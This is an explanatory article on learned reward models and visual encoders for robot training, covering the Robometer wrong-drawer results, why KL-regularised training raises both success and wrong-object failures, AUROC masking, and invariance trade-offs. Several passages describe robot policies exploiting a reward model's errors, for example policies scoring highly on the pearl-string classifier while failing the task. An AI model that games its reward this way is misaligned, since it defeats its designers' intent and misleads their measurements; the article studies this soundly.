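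These goals are written instructions, not images, which limits what the experiment can show about over-invariant encoders. Luo and colleagues rescored stored videos after changing only the instruction. With "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell to about 0.01, so Robometer does use the instruction to identify the kind of task. But when the instruction named the upper drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75 against 0.60). Robometer may therefore be matching words to objects badly, as with CLIP's captions and colours, rather than discarding a visual feature. The test doesn't show whether its internal features record which drawer moved.

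The larger RoboReward model failed the same test, even though its training included videos paired with the wrong instructions. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the same action on a different object in the scene.

### Why both outcomes grow

What optimisation does with the scores is the same whether they come from matching words or from a latent distance. Luo and colleagues use a standard model of cautious training, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Let outcome *i* have old probability pᵢ, new probability qᵢ and reward rᵢ. Training then maximises

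Σ qᵢ rᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The new probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each qᵢ is the same constant. Solving for qᵢ gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Take the drawer policy's starting shares, assume that successes and wrong-object failures both score 0.6 and other failures 0.2, and set β to 0.4.

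| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score / 0.4) | Old share × exp | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.771 | 30% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | 0.6 | 4.48 | 0.632 | 25% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.133 | 45% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 2.536. Both drawers earn the same reward, so the ratio of successes to wrong-object failures doesn't change. Both outcomes become more common because they resemble the goal more than the other failures do. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore increase without scoring higher than successes. As long as the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average score exceeds the average over all attempts, which is about 0.33 here.

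The assumed scores are close to Robometer's real averages of 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the real scores, with β chosen to match the gain in reward, they predicted rises of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures. The actual rises averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. The formula can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

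More optimisation does not remove the problem. As β approaches zero in the example, the other failures disappear, but 45% of attempts still open the wrong drawer.

If the wrong drawer scores slightly higher, success can rise and then fall. With a score of 0.7 for the wrong drawer and β still at 0.4, success rises from 17% to 28%. With β at 0.05, it falls to 14% and wrong-object failures reach 86%. Luo and colleagues saw a similar drop in success when they froze the policy and trained only a small selector. The selector chose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, which the policy turns into actions. In two runs with one training algorithm, successes out of 64 attempts fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53.

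### How an accurate-looking reward model hides the fault

Before training, an engineer would normally check whether the reward model separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect model gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 attempts.

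That figure is a weighted average of two comparisons:

AUROC(success, all failures) = λ · AUROC(success, wrong object) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(success, other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The starting policy had 72 of these and 352 other failures, so λ is 72/424, or about 0.17. Robometer scored 0.539 on the first comparison and 0.914 on the second:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

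Robometer is hardly better than chance at telling the right drawer from the wrong one. But 83% of the comparisons behind its overall AUROC are between a success and an attempt that barely moved anything, which are easy to tell apart. Even a model that always preferred the wrong drawer, and so scored 0 on the drawer comparison, would have an overall AUROC of about 0.76.

Lee and colleagues' finding that accuracy correlates with later success is compatible with this. A more accurate model can lead to more successes even if its remaining errors involve the one kind of failure that training makes more common.

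### A prediction made before training

Because the formula needs only the starting policy's attempts and their scores, Luo and colleagues could test it on a second task before training anything. A robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or a nearly identical red. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. In this case, it matters whether decoy stacks score higher than target stacks, rather than higher than the average attempt.

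With the near-red decoy, Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers therefore predicted that training would increase wrong-object stacks only if the decoy stood in that position. Robometer distinguished the blue decoy from the target more easily. When training mixed both decoys, the combined scores favoured the target's position, even though scores with the near-red decoy alone would have favoured the other.

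| Position of the target | Decoy in training | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Second | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| First | Near-red and blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions held. The true reward eliminated wrong-object stacks in the first arrangement, so the task was learnable there. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two arrangements where Robometer worked, so the same reward model can be harmful or useful depending on the positions of two cubes.

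This is good evidence for the explanation, but the formula alone was not enough to make the predictions. The researchers also had to know that the policy makes a single choice of position for both decoys. If they had applied the formula to each decoy separately, they would have made the wrong prediction for the near-red decoy in the mixed arrangement.

The same reasoning gives a check that an engineer can run before training:

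1. Run the starting policy once on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. For the drawers, these are all attempts, and for the cubes, they are the target stacks.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts. Luo and colleagues applied it in nine studies, seven of them before training, and its prediction was right in all nine. It also works with real video. In the physical robot's trials before training, wrong-object failures averaged 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials together, which correctly indicates an increase.

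The check doesn't require a written instruction, so an engineer could use negative latent distance as the score. But a person or a simulator has to label the attempts independently of the encoder, and someone has to think of the wrong outcome first. If the starting policy never moves the blue block, the check can't detect that the measure would accept moving it.

### Removing the reward for the wrong object

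When the check rejects a reward, training more gently only slows the increase in wrong-object failures. Subtracting each video's score for the upper-drawer instruction from its score for the middle-drawer instruction made the ranking worse, with an AUROC of 0.19 between successes and wrong-object failures.

Luo and colleagues instead changed the pictures that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer sees. They returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then rendered new pictures and scored those. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new pictures show the drawer in its starting position, so the attempt appears to have achieved little.

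Wrong-object failures' average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61. Training with this re-rendered reward raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, about the same as training with the true reward. In the cube arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong-object stacks disappeared. On the physical robot, the resulting policies succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

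Two controls show that the reset is what matters. When the researchers re-rendered the pictures without moving anything back, the policies still stacked the wrong cube in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, reduced successes in the drawer task from 88 to 25 out of 512. Of the 88 original successes, 85 had also nudged another drawer, so the rule turned nearly all of them into false negatives.

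Re-rendering needs no labels for success or failure, but it needs a simulator that can move each object separately and a list of the objects that the task concerns. It removes only the reward for moving objects that are not on the list. If the arm leaves the red block on the wrong side of the tray, the block stays there in the new pictures because it is on the list, so an encoder that ignores its position will still score the result as a success.

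## Why no fixed representation suits every task

Re-rendering worked for the drawers because Luo and colleagues knew which drawer the instruction named and could reset the others. An engineer who trains one encoder for many tasks can't do this, because the tasks come later and concern different things. A short proof shows that no single encoder can ignore exactly the right features for every task if two of the tasks sort the possible scenes differently.

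Suppose a robot arm has to put either a red block or a blue block on a tray. One person wants either block on the left side of the tray. Another wants the red block anywhere on it.

| Scene | "Any block on the left" | "The red block, anywhere" |
|---|---|---|
| Red block on the left | right | right |
| Blue block on the left | right | wrong |
| Red block on the right | wrong | right |
| Blue block on the right | wrong | wrong |

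Each task sorts the four scenes into two classes and treats the scenes within a class alike. Write s ~ s′ if "any block on the left" treats two scenes alike, and s ≈ s′ if "the red block, anywhere" does. An encoder *f* merges exactly a task's classes if it gives two scenes the same latent state when the task treats them alike, and only then. If *f* did this for both tasks, every pair of scenes would satisfy

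s ~ s′ ⇔ f(s) = f(s′) ⇔ s ≈ s′

and the two tasks would sort the scenes identically. They don't, since the top two rows are alike for one person and different for the other. When two tasks do sort scenes identically, an encoder that outputs only the class serves both. That holds even for "any block on the left" and "no block on the left", which want opposite things, because the encoder only has to tell the classes apart.

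Sufficiency is a weaker requirement, since a sufficient encoder may keep more distinctions than a task needs. An encoder sufficient for both tasks must separate any two scenes that either person would judge differently. Each of the four rows in the table has a different pair of verdicts, so the encoder has to keep both colour and side. Each further yes-or-no task can split every existing class in two, so ten such tasks can require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 latent states.

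A goal image can show any state, and somebody may want exactly that state. For two different states s and s′, the task "reach exactly s" accepts one and rejects the other, so an encoder that is sufficient for every possible goal state must keep all states apart. Such encoders exist, since an unaltered copy of the image can be one, but they ignore no distractor. (Forward information, which Rakelly and colleagues proved sufficient for every reward, has nearly the same drawback, because it keeps everything predictable.)

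### Keeping everything does not fix the distance

An encoder that keeps all states apart still has to work with a distance, and the two people need different distances. Both can supply the same goal image *g*, with the red block on the left. Let X be the scene with a blue block on the left, and Y the scene with the red block on the right. The person who wants any block on the left needs

d(X, g) < d(Y, g)

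and the person who wants the red block needs

d(Y, g) < d(X, g)

A fixed distance gives both people the same two numbers, so it ranks X and Y wrongly for at least one of them. This holds for any encoder and any formula for *d*. Choosing a separate success threshold for each person doesn't help, because a threshold can accept X and reject Y only if X is closer to the goal. Encoder A in the opening example has this problem because it puts a blue block on the left and a red block on the right both at distance 1 from the goal.

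The conflict disappears if the arm can reproduce the goal image exactly, because a red block on the left satisfies both people. It matters when the arm can't, perhaps because the red block is out of reach or the left side of the tray is full. Requiring an exact match avoids choosing between X and Y, but then the new tablecloth counts as failure too.

A trained classifier does not have this difficulty, because it can learn to ignore some of the numbers in the latent state. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) tested two collections of small photographs, appending a colour histogram to each latent state while leaving the classifier's predictions unchanged. The measured distance between a picture and its recoloured copy rose by 0.13 on one collection and 0.15 on the other. A classifier can therefore be equally accurate with two representations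 whose distances behave quite differently, so its accuracy does not show which one would make a good reward.

### What merging states buys

Engineers still have a good reason to merge states, because a system then needs fewer examples to learn a task. In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) calculate how many fewer in an idealised case. They consider a family of tasks in which certain changes to an image, such as cropping or recolouring, never affect its label. These changes divide all images into *m* classes, and a task belongs to the family if it gives every image in a class the same label.

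Dubois and colleagues prove that the ideal encoder for linear probes has to meet three conditions:

- A linear probe can read an image's class from its latent state.
- All images in a class have the same latent state.
- The latent states span at least *m* − 1 dimensions.

With such an encoder, a single labelled example teaches the probe the right label for a whole class. In the worst case, the probe mislabels every class it has not seen. If the classes are equally likely, the chance that a new image comes from a class missing from *n* random examples is

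(1 − 1/m)ⁿ

which is the worst-case risk that Dubois and colleagues derive. With 20 examples, it is 0.12 for 10 classes and 0.82 for 100.

The tray has four classes when only colour and side matter, and 20 examples bring the worst-case risk down to 0.003. If the encoder also records which of 50 tablecloths is on the table, there are 200 classes, and the risk with the same 20 examples is 0.90. The encoder also needs 199 dimensions for linear probes to solve every task on those classes, more than the 192 in LeWorldModel's latent state. The formula describes the worst case, so a probe on a real encoder may do much better if the tablecloth is easy to ignore.

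A goal image is a single example, with no examples of wrong states. Nothing in it indicates that the tablecloth is irrelevant, so the distance can tolerate a new tablecloth only if that tolerance is already built into the encoder.

Dubois and colleagues conclude that augmentations should merge as many images as possible while preserving the labels. This is sound advice for a known family of tasks, but it doesn't determine which labels to preserve when the encoder will serve unknown tasks. They give CLIP's captions as an example of large-scale merging, though such captions can also merge images that differ only in whether an object is on the left or the right.

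### No neutral measure of similarity

One might try to avoid favouring any task by counting every property equally. Satosi Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem shows that such a measure can't tell any pair of objects from any other pair. Imafuku (2025), in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*, gives the count. Take *n* objects, and let a predicate be any yes-or-no property, so that each predicate picks out a subset of the objects. To count the predicates that are true of both x and y, put those two in the subset. Each of the other *n* − 2 objects can then be in or out, which gives

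2ⁿ⁻²

shared predicates. The number doesn't depend on x and y, so an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

For the four tray scenes, every pair shares 2² = 4 predicates. A red block on the left and a red block on the right share "red", "red or on the left", "red or on the right" and the predicate that is true of every scene. A red block on the left and a blue block on the right have neither colour nor side in common, but they also share four:

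- "red on the left or blue on the right"
- "on the left or blue"
- "on the right or red"
- the predicate that is true of every scene

A person who wants the red block on one side and the blue block on the other cares about exactly the property "red on the left or blue on the right." Excluding that property as contrived means deciding that some tasks matter more than others.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same count in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). He argued that counting only important properties would not solve the problem, because importance is "a highly volatile matter, varying with every shift of context and interest". At an airport check-in, a spectator may compare pieces of luggage by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner.

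Another of Goodman's examples has the same structure as the two blocks. Three glasses hold water, hydrochloric acid and water with a drop of red dye. The water and the acid look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together. This case is harder for a robot than the blocks because a camera may record no difference between the water and the acid, in which case even an encoder that kept every pixel would not be sufficient.

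Goodman went further and argued that similarity becomes unnecessary once someone specifies the respect in which two things are similar. Calling two blocks similar in being red just means that both are red. Likewise, if a program had a complete list of the features that must match, it could check them directly without using latent distance. People use goal images to avoid writing such lists, so latent distance can still be useful, but Goodman's objection explains why it can't supply the list.

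*Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* (2022) calls the ugly duckling theorem's conclusion absurd and treats that as a reason to question its assumptions. Imafuku avoids the conclusion by weighting each predicate according to the length of the computer program that expresses it. Shorter programs count for more, so "red" outweighs "red on the left or blue on the right". A single parameter controls how strongly length matters, and the theorem holds again when length doesn't matter at all. This is a principled way to get a useful measure of similarity, but the measure is fixed, and the two people with the same goal image need different ones. In later accounts of similarity, psychologists let the weights of features change with the context, accepting Goodman's observation but rejecting his conclusion that similarity is of little use.

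### The same augmentation can help or harm

These arguments show that tasks can conflict, but not how often this matters in practice. Experiments with augmentations show that it matters for ordinary tasks.

Ericsson and Gouk (2021), in *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, trained three copies of one network on ImageNet with the same contrastive method. They trained the spatial model with only crops and mirror flips, the appearance model with only colour changes, conversion to grey and blur, and the default model with all of these. They then altered 1,000 new images and measured the cosine similarity between the latent states before and after, where 1 means the change made no difference.

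| Change to the image | Spatial model | Appearance model | Default model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Rotation | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Hue | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Conversion to grey | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Each specialised model gained one invariance and lost some of the other. The spatial model became more sensitive to hue than an untrained network, which scored 0.60 for hue. The invariances carried over to real changes to some degree. On photographs of objects from different viewpoints, the similarity was 0.88 for the spatial model and 0.64 for the appearance model.

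The best model depended on the task. Models trained with spatial or default augmentations were better at recognising objects, while the model trained with appearance augmentations was better at estimating an object's pose. The spatial model was also better at estimating colour. The default model is the usual choice, but it does comparatively badly at estimating pose. It would be even worse as a measure of success for some goals, because mirrored and recoloured scenes both score above 0.9 on average.

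Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured what information a representation loses when one augmentation is added to training. They trained a linear probe to identify which of four angles an image had been rotated by. With representations from MoCo, a standard contrastive method, the probe was right 61.1% of the time. Adding random rotations to the training lowered this to 43.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy at naming objects also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

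Their alternative gives one network several outputs, each with its own latent space. One space ignores all the augmentations, and each of the others ignores all but one. In the colour space, for example, training pulls together copies that have the same colour change but different rotations, and pushes apart copies whose colours differ. The shared part of the network then has to keep information about both colour and rotation. When training included rotations, this version identified the rotation angle correctly 65.2% of the time and the object 80.2% of the time.

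Even within this method, the choice of augmentation favoured some tasks over others. On photographs of objects from unusual viewpoints, the version with rotation was the most accurate at 34.2%, compared with 30.1% for the version with random textures and 29.2% for MoCo. On images with added noise, blur and similar damage, the version with textures was the most accurate at 51.3%, compared with 48.2% for MoCo and 42.7% for the version with rotation.

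Joining the separate spaces end to end did best on several tests. On a collection of 1,010 species, accuracy rose from 36.2% for MoCo to 46.1%. But with only five labelled examples of each kind of flower, the joined spaces scored 68.1%, while the smaller shared representation scored 70.9%. That would fit the formula of Dubois and colleagues, in which extra distinctions do the most harm when examples are few, though the experiment did not test the formula.

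The same conflict arises with audio. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024), which adapts this method to music, explains that shifting the pitch of training clips should help a model recognise genre, since a song's genre doesn't depend on its key. But a listener who wants to find songs in the same key needs a model that stays sensitive to pitch. The paper concludes that a contrastive model is never truly generic.

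However, an augmentation that conflicts with a task does not always ruin performance on it. *Feature Dropout* (2022) points out that hue shifts and conversion to grey are standard augmentations even though recognising bird species depends on colour. This practice would be hard to explain if augmentations worked only by making networks invariant. Colour augmentations in a training recipe are therefore a reason to suspect that an encoder has lost colour, but they do not prove it.

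### Robots that stop seeing colour

Robot experiments show the same dependence on the task. In *When Does Cross-View Consistency Matter in Multi-View Appearance Augmentation?* (2026), one kind of appearance augmentation raised a robot policy's success by an estimated 10 points on average, but its effect on individual tasks ranged from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 48.3. Adopting the augmentation for every task based on the average would therefore reduce success on at least one of them.

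*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) gives the clearest case. The researchers looked for spotlight settings that made vision-language-action models fail. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On one set of simulated tasks, the worst spotlight cut success from 89.4% to zero. The researchers then trained a second model on images with randomly changed hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. By this measure, the augmentation solved the problem, because the second model succeeded in 93.2% of attempts under a spotlight optimised to make it fail.

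They then tested the models on a real robot arm, asking for either the red or the blue ball. Under normal light, the arm succeeded in 78.8% of 80 trials without augmentation, but in at most 48.8% with it. An arm that always grasped a ball but chose at random would succeed about 50% of the time, so the augmented model may have been close to ignoring colour. It also kept up to 90.5% success when given grey images, which supports that reading. Every instruction named the right colour, but training had taught the model to disregard the evidence it needed to follow it.

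Watanabe and colleagues fixed the problem by leaving hue out of the random changes. The arm then picked the right ball in 95.0% of trials, and in 88.8% under the spotlight. This works well for tasks that depend on hue. But the random changes still alter saturation and brightness, so the arm would probably have trouble if someone asked for the pale red ball and not the dark red one.

### The same bed or any bed

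We can't tell whether a change matters from its size either. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, trained agents to find an object such as a bed in simulated houses. An attempt succeeded if the object was in view and within 1.5 m. After training, they changed one aspect of a house at a time, keeping the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same. They measured how far each change shifted the distribution of colours in the agent's view, on a scale of 255 grey levels.

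The table shows the results for an agent that learned its encoder and behaviour together using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method.

| Change to the house | Shift in colours (grey levels) | PPO success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.94 |
| Different goal object of the same type | about 1 | 0.58 |
| Lighting | 5.6 | 0.95 |
| Sky | 5.4 | 0.75 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 8 to 71 | 0.59 |

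Swapping the goal object barely changed the image statistics, but it lowered the agents' success as much as repainting the whole house did. New lighting changed the statistics more but did not lower success. Among changes that left the walls and floors alone, the rank correlation between the colour shift and the average drop in success across all agents was only 0.37.

Agents with a world model or a frozen general-purpose encoder performed better after the swap, all keeping a success rate of at least 0.82. In one house, PPO's success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.33, while that of TD-MPC2, a world-model agent, stayed at 0.99.

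The benchmark defines the task as reaching any object of the named type, so TD-MPC2 did well and PPO was too sensitive to appearance. If the person instead meant one particular bed, the one with their own things on it, and somebody had replaced it, every arrival at the replacement would be a false success. TD-MPC2 would be wrong 99% of the time in that house, and PPO 33%. The houses, the agents and their movements are the same in both cases, and the image doesn't show which bed the person meant.

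These agents got their rewards from the simulator rather than from a latent distance to a goal image, so the study doesn't test over-invariance directly. The goal also stayed in the same place throughout training, so an agent could succeed by learning the route. A high score after the swap may therefore mean that the agent hardly relied on seeing the bed.

Frozen encoders differed in what they ignored. When the surfaces, lighting and sky all changed, PPO succeeded in 72% of attempts with DINOv2 features, 47% with features from an image JEPA and 35% with features from a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images. Someone who chooses a pretrained encoder therefore also chooses its invariances, usually without knowing what they are.

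### Real tasks are not random

The strongest reply to arguments of this kind is that they give tasks nobody would ever set the same weight as realistic ones. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) make this reply to a related result, the no free lunch theorem, in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Under one version of the theorem, every learning method is right on exactly 50% of unseen examples when averaged over all possible ways of labelling data with two labels. People often cite the theorem as proof that each problem needs its own specialised method.

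Goldblum and colleagues object that nearly all of those labellings are random noise. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. At most about one in 1,000 strings of bits can be shortened by 11 bits or more, so a random labelling almost never has a short description. Real data do have short descriptions, and the researchers showed this by using trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below their original size, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

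They also found that a single preference for simple patterns works across very different subjects. They rearranged tables on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, although the images had no meaningful spatial layout. This matches the history of the field, in which a few general architectures have replaced many specialised ones.

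The reply is convincing if the demand is that an encoder serve every possible goal. With 1,000 states there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no tasks, and almost all of them are arbitrary lists of states. But people ask for things like a block on the left or a closed drawer. An encoder can safely represent two positions of a shadow identically if no real task depends on the difference. DINOv2 features succeeded with two different learning methods in the house study, which is some evidence that one set of invariances can suit many tasks people care about.

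But the argument about the red and blue blocks needs only two tasks, not an average over many. "Any block on the left" and "the red block, anywhere" are both short, ordinary requests, so a preference for simplicity gives no reason to favour either. If 95 of 100 people want any block, an encoder that ignores colour scores well on average, but for the other five the agent wrongly counts a success whenever the arm picks up the blue one. Goldblum and colleagues are also defending learning methods, which receive labelled examples of each new task, whereas an agent with a fixed latent distance receives a goal image that fits both requests.

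A more practical response is to keep several invariances side by side. Ericsson and Gouk joined the latent states of their spatial and appearance models and got strong results on every task they tried, from recognition to pose. Their results and the joined spaces of Xiao and colleagues are good evidence that one stored representation can hold what very different tasks need.

It does not give those tasks a common distance. Each of them trains its own readout on the joined latent state, and the readout learns from labels which part to use. Without a readout, the squared distance between two joined latent states is just the sum

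d² = d₁² + d₂²

of the squared distances in the two parts. Suppose d₁ records only the block's colour and d₂ only its side, and each is 1 when the block differs from the goal image. A blue block on the left and a red block on the right are then both at distance 1, and neither person gets a useful ranking. Multiplying d₁² by zero would serve the person who wants any block on the left, and multiplying d₂² by zero would serve the person who wants the red one. The joined representation makes both choices possible, as do encoders with adjustable invariance, but something other than the goal image has to determine which weight is zero.

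## Repairs that bring in information about the task

A goal image doesn't show which differences matter, so the person has to supply that information with measurements, more pictures, labelled examples, comparisons between videos, or a sentence. These take very different amounts of work, and each covers only some of the features that might matter.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 100 papers in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*. They want a robot's representation to capture everything relevant to the task, leave out everything irrelevant, require little human effort and be explainable. The first requirement rules out over-invariance, and the second rules out distractor sensitivity. They conclude that better-structured representations match the person's more closely but always require more human effort.

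They score the match between the robot's representation φ_R and the person's own representation φ_H as

ψ = −min_F Σ ‖F φ_R − φ_H‖² − λ · (number of dimensions of φ_R)

The sum is over possible situations, and F is the linear map that best predicts the person's representation from the robot's. The prediction error increases if the robot's representation leaves out the block, and each extra dimension needed to record the tablecloth adds a penalty of λ.

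No one can observe φ_H directly, so practical methods need indirect evidence of it. Like a probe, the score can also fail to show that a feature barely affects latent distance, because F can amplify that feature.

### Measuring what decides success

The most explicit information about the task is a list of the quantities that decide success, with their true values in the training recordings. Hara and Suzuki use such a list as a training target. In their stacking task, a linear probe on LeWorldModel's latent states missed the hand's position by a median of 3.2 cm, more than the 2 cm the task allows. With three frozen pretrained encoders, the error ranged from 2.1 to 4.0 cm.

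For each quantity *p* with *d* coordinates, they add this term to the loss:

(λ/d) · (mean ‖W zₜ − pₜ‖² + mean ‖W ẑₜ − pₜ‖²)

W is a linear head that reads the quantity from both the encoded latent state z and the predicted one ẑ. Sharing the head matters because the planner compares a predicted latent state with an encoded goal, so both must record the position the same way. The researchers discard W after training, and the planner still uses ordinary latent distance. Training with the hand's position cut the probe's error from 3.2 to 0.14 cm.

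The table shows the percentage-point change in success for different supervised quantities. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. In the coffee task, a robot puts a pod into a machine.

| Task and model | Success before | Hand only | Object only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, LeWorldModel | 30.1% | −1.3 | −0.4 | +5.1* |
| Coffee, LeWorldModel | 34.0% | 0.0 | +3.9* | −0.6 |
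| Cube, LeWorldModel | 68.5% | +0.3 | +3.4* | +3.3* |
| Push-T, LeWorldModel | 91.5% | +2.0* | +0.2 | +3.5* |
| Stacking, frozen DINOv2 | 32.0% | +7.1* | −7.7* | +4.2* |

The best version for each of the four tasks gained 3 to 5 points over LeWorldModel, but it wasn't always the one that supervised everything in the success criterion. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because five stacking models supervised with both quantities gained between 1.4 and 11.4 points, depending on the random seed and the weight of the loss.

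The averages don't show that supervising only the hand or only the objects helped on one kind of stacking trial and hurt on the other. In about half of the trials, the cubes were already close enough to their goal positions and only the hand had to move. Supervising the hand alone raised LeWorldModel's success on these trials by 5.9 points but lowered it by 8.2 points on trials where a cube had to move. Supervising the objects alone lowered success by 7.9 points when only the hand had to move and raised it by 6.8 points when a cube did. Supervising both raised success by 9.1 points when only the hand had to move, but by just 1.2 points, which could be chance, when a cube did. Even with both supervised, the model completed only about 17% of the trials that required moving a cube.

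Restoring one feature can also make another harder to read. When Hara and Suzuki supervised only the hand, the probe's error for the bottom cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 to 3.49 cm. This error exceeded the 4 cm tolerance in 43% of images, up from 3%.

However, a more accurate readout doesn't guarantee better planning. Supervising the hand on a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder cut the error in its predicted position from 1.18 to 0.58 cm, but the planning success rate fell from 29.5% to 24.4%. Neither rescaling the latent dimensions nor measuring distance along the directions that encode the hand's position restored the original success rate, and the cause of the drop remains unknown.

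A robot can calculate its hand's position from its joints, but recording an object's position requires motion capture or a separate estimator. The camera image must also contain enough information to determine the target value, which is not the case in Reacher. The recorded joint angles there count full turns, so the same pose can have values 2π apart. The head's median error was 0.53 radians, ten times the tolerance, and supervising the angles did not improve success.

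A benchmark's own success criterion may also reflect the person's wishes poorly. Push-T adds the squared position errors of the pushing disk and the block, and in the median trial the disk accounted for 86% of the total, which is the same problem described earlier for the arm.

The new loss doesn't penalize the encoder for keeping information about the tablecloth. Hara and Suzuki didn't test changed backgrounds, but PhyLatent, which also supervises physical quantities, succeeded less often than LeWorldModel when the background changed. The new loss also doesn't require the encoder to keep the block's colour, because these criteria contain only positions and angles.

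### Several pictures of success

A person who can't measure positions can still take several pictures of the goal. If the red block is on the left in every picture but the tablecloth differs, the tablecloth evidently doesn't matter.

Suppose an irrelevant feature has two equally likely values and varies independently between pictures. The chance that it has the same value in all of five pictures is

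2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16

With ten such features, an average of 10/16, or about 0.6, stay constant and look as though they matter. The chance that at least one stays constant is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. Ten pictures reduce the average number of misleading features to 0.02, but only if the features are free to vary from picture to picture. Someone who takes all ten at one table on one afternoon may never change the tablecloth, and then the pictures give no evidence that the tablecloth is irrelevant.

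Ignoring every feature that varies can also go wrong. If a person accepts only a red block on the left or a blue block on the right, both colour and side vary among the pictures of success. A system that checks each feature separately would ignore both and accept a blue block on the left.

Pictures of success don't show what failure looks like. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) describes a way to learn this from earlier tasks. For arranging objects on a real robot, the researchers collected 122 tasks, each with about 25 pictures of success and 45 of failure. They then trained the starting weights θ of a classifier so that a small adjustment would adapt it to a new task:

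θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ; five pictures of success)

Here L is the classification error and α sets the size of the adjustment. During training, the researchers tested the adjusted classifier on other pictures of the same task, including pictures of failures, and changed θ to reduce its errors. The arm's position was random in every picture, so the classifier could learn to ignore it before anyone set a new goal.

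In a simulated navigation test with 45 trials, agents using the inferred classifier reached the right object 77.8% of the time. Agents using distance in an autoencoder's latent space succeeded 44% of the time, and those using pixel distance 33%. On the real robot, unfamiliar distractors caused the most failures. In the pearl-string task, most of the policies that performed poorly still got high scores from the classifier, so they were exploiting its errors.

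The earlier tasks also influence which features the classifier can learn to use. In the pearl-string tasks, the researchers varied the string's colour and position within each task because only its shape mattered, so five pictures of a red string would probably not teach this classifier that the string has to be red.

### Comparisons between videos

People can often say which of two attempts they prefer even when they can't list the features behind their preference. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, use such judgements to train the encoder. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), asks a person to rank three videos and trains the encoder to put the second-best video closer to the best than the worst one is. The model's probability of this ordering is

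P = exp(−d₂) / (exp(−d₂) + exp(−d₃))

where d₂ and d₃ are the distances from the best video to the second-best and the worst. If d₂ is 1 and d₃ is 2, P is 0.73. Moving the worst video out to a distance of 4 raises P to 0.95, so training spreads the videos apart along features that explain the person's rankings.

Optimal transport measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames so that the total distance between matched frames in latent space is as small as possible. The same method gives the reward by matching the robot's frames with those of a demonstration the person likes.

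In the first experiments, a simulated person with a known reward provided 150 rankings. A simulated arm had to push two objects into a goal area, preferably as a group. With RAPL, the arm succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as with the true reward. Policies trained with the other learned rewards succeeded no more than about 10% of the time. One of these rewards came from a model trained directly on the same 150 rankings. Others used RAPL's frame matching with different encoders, so the matching alone doesn't explain the gain. With only 25 rankings, RAPL still succeeded about 45% of the time.

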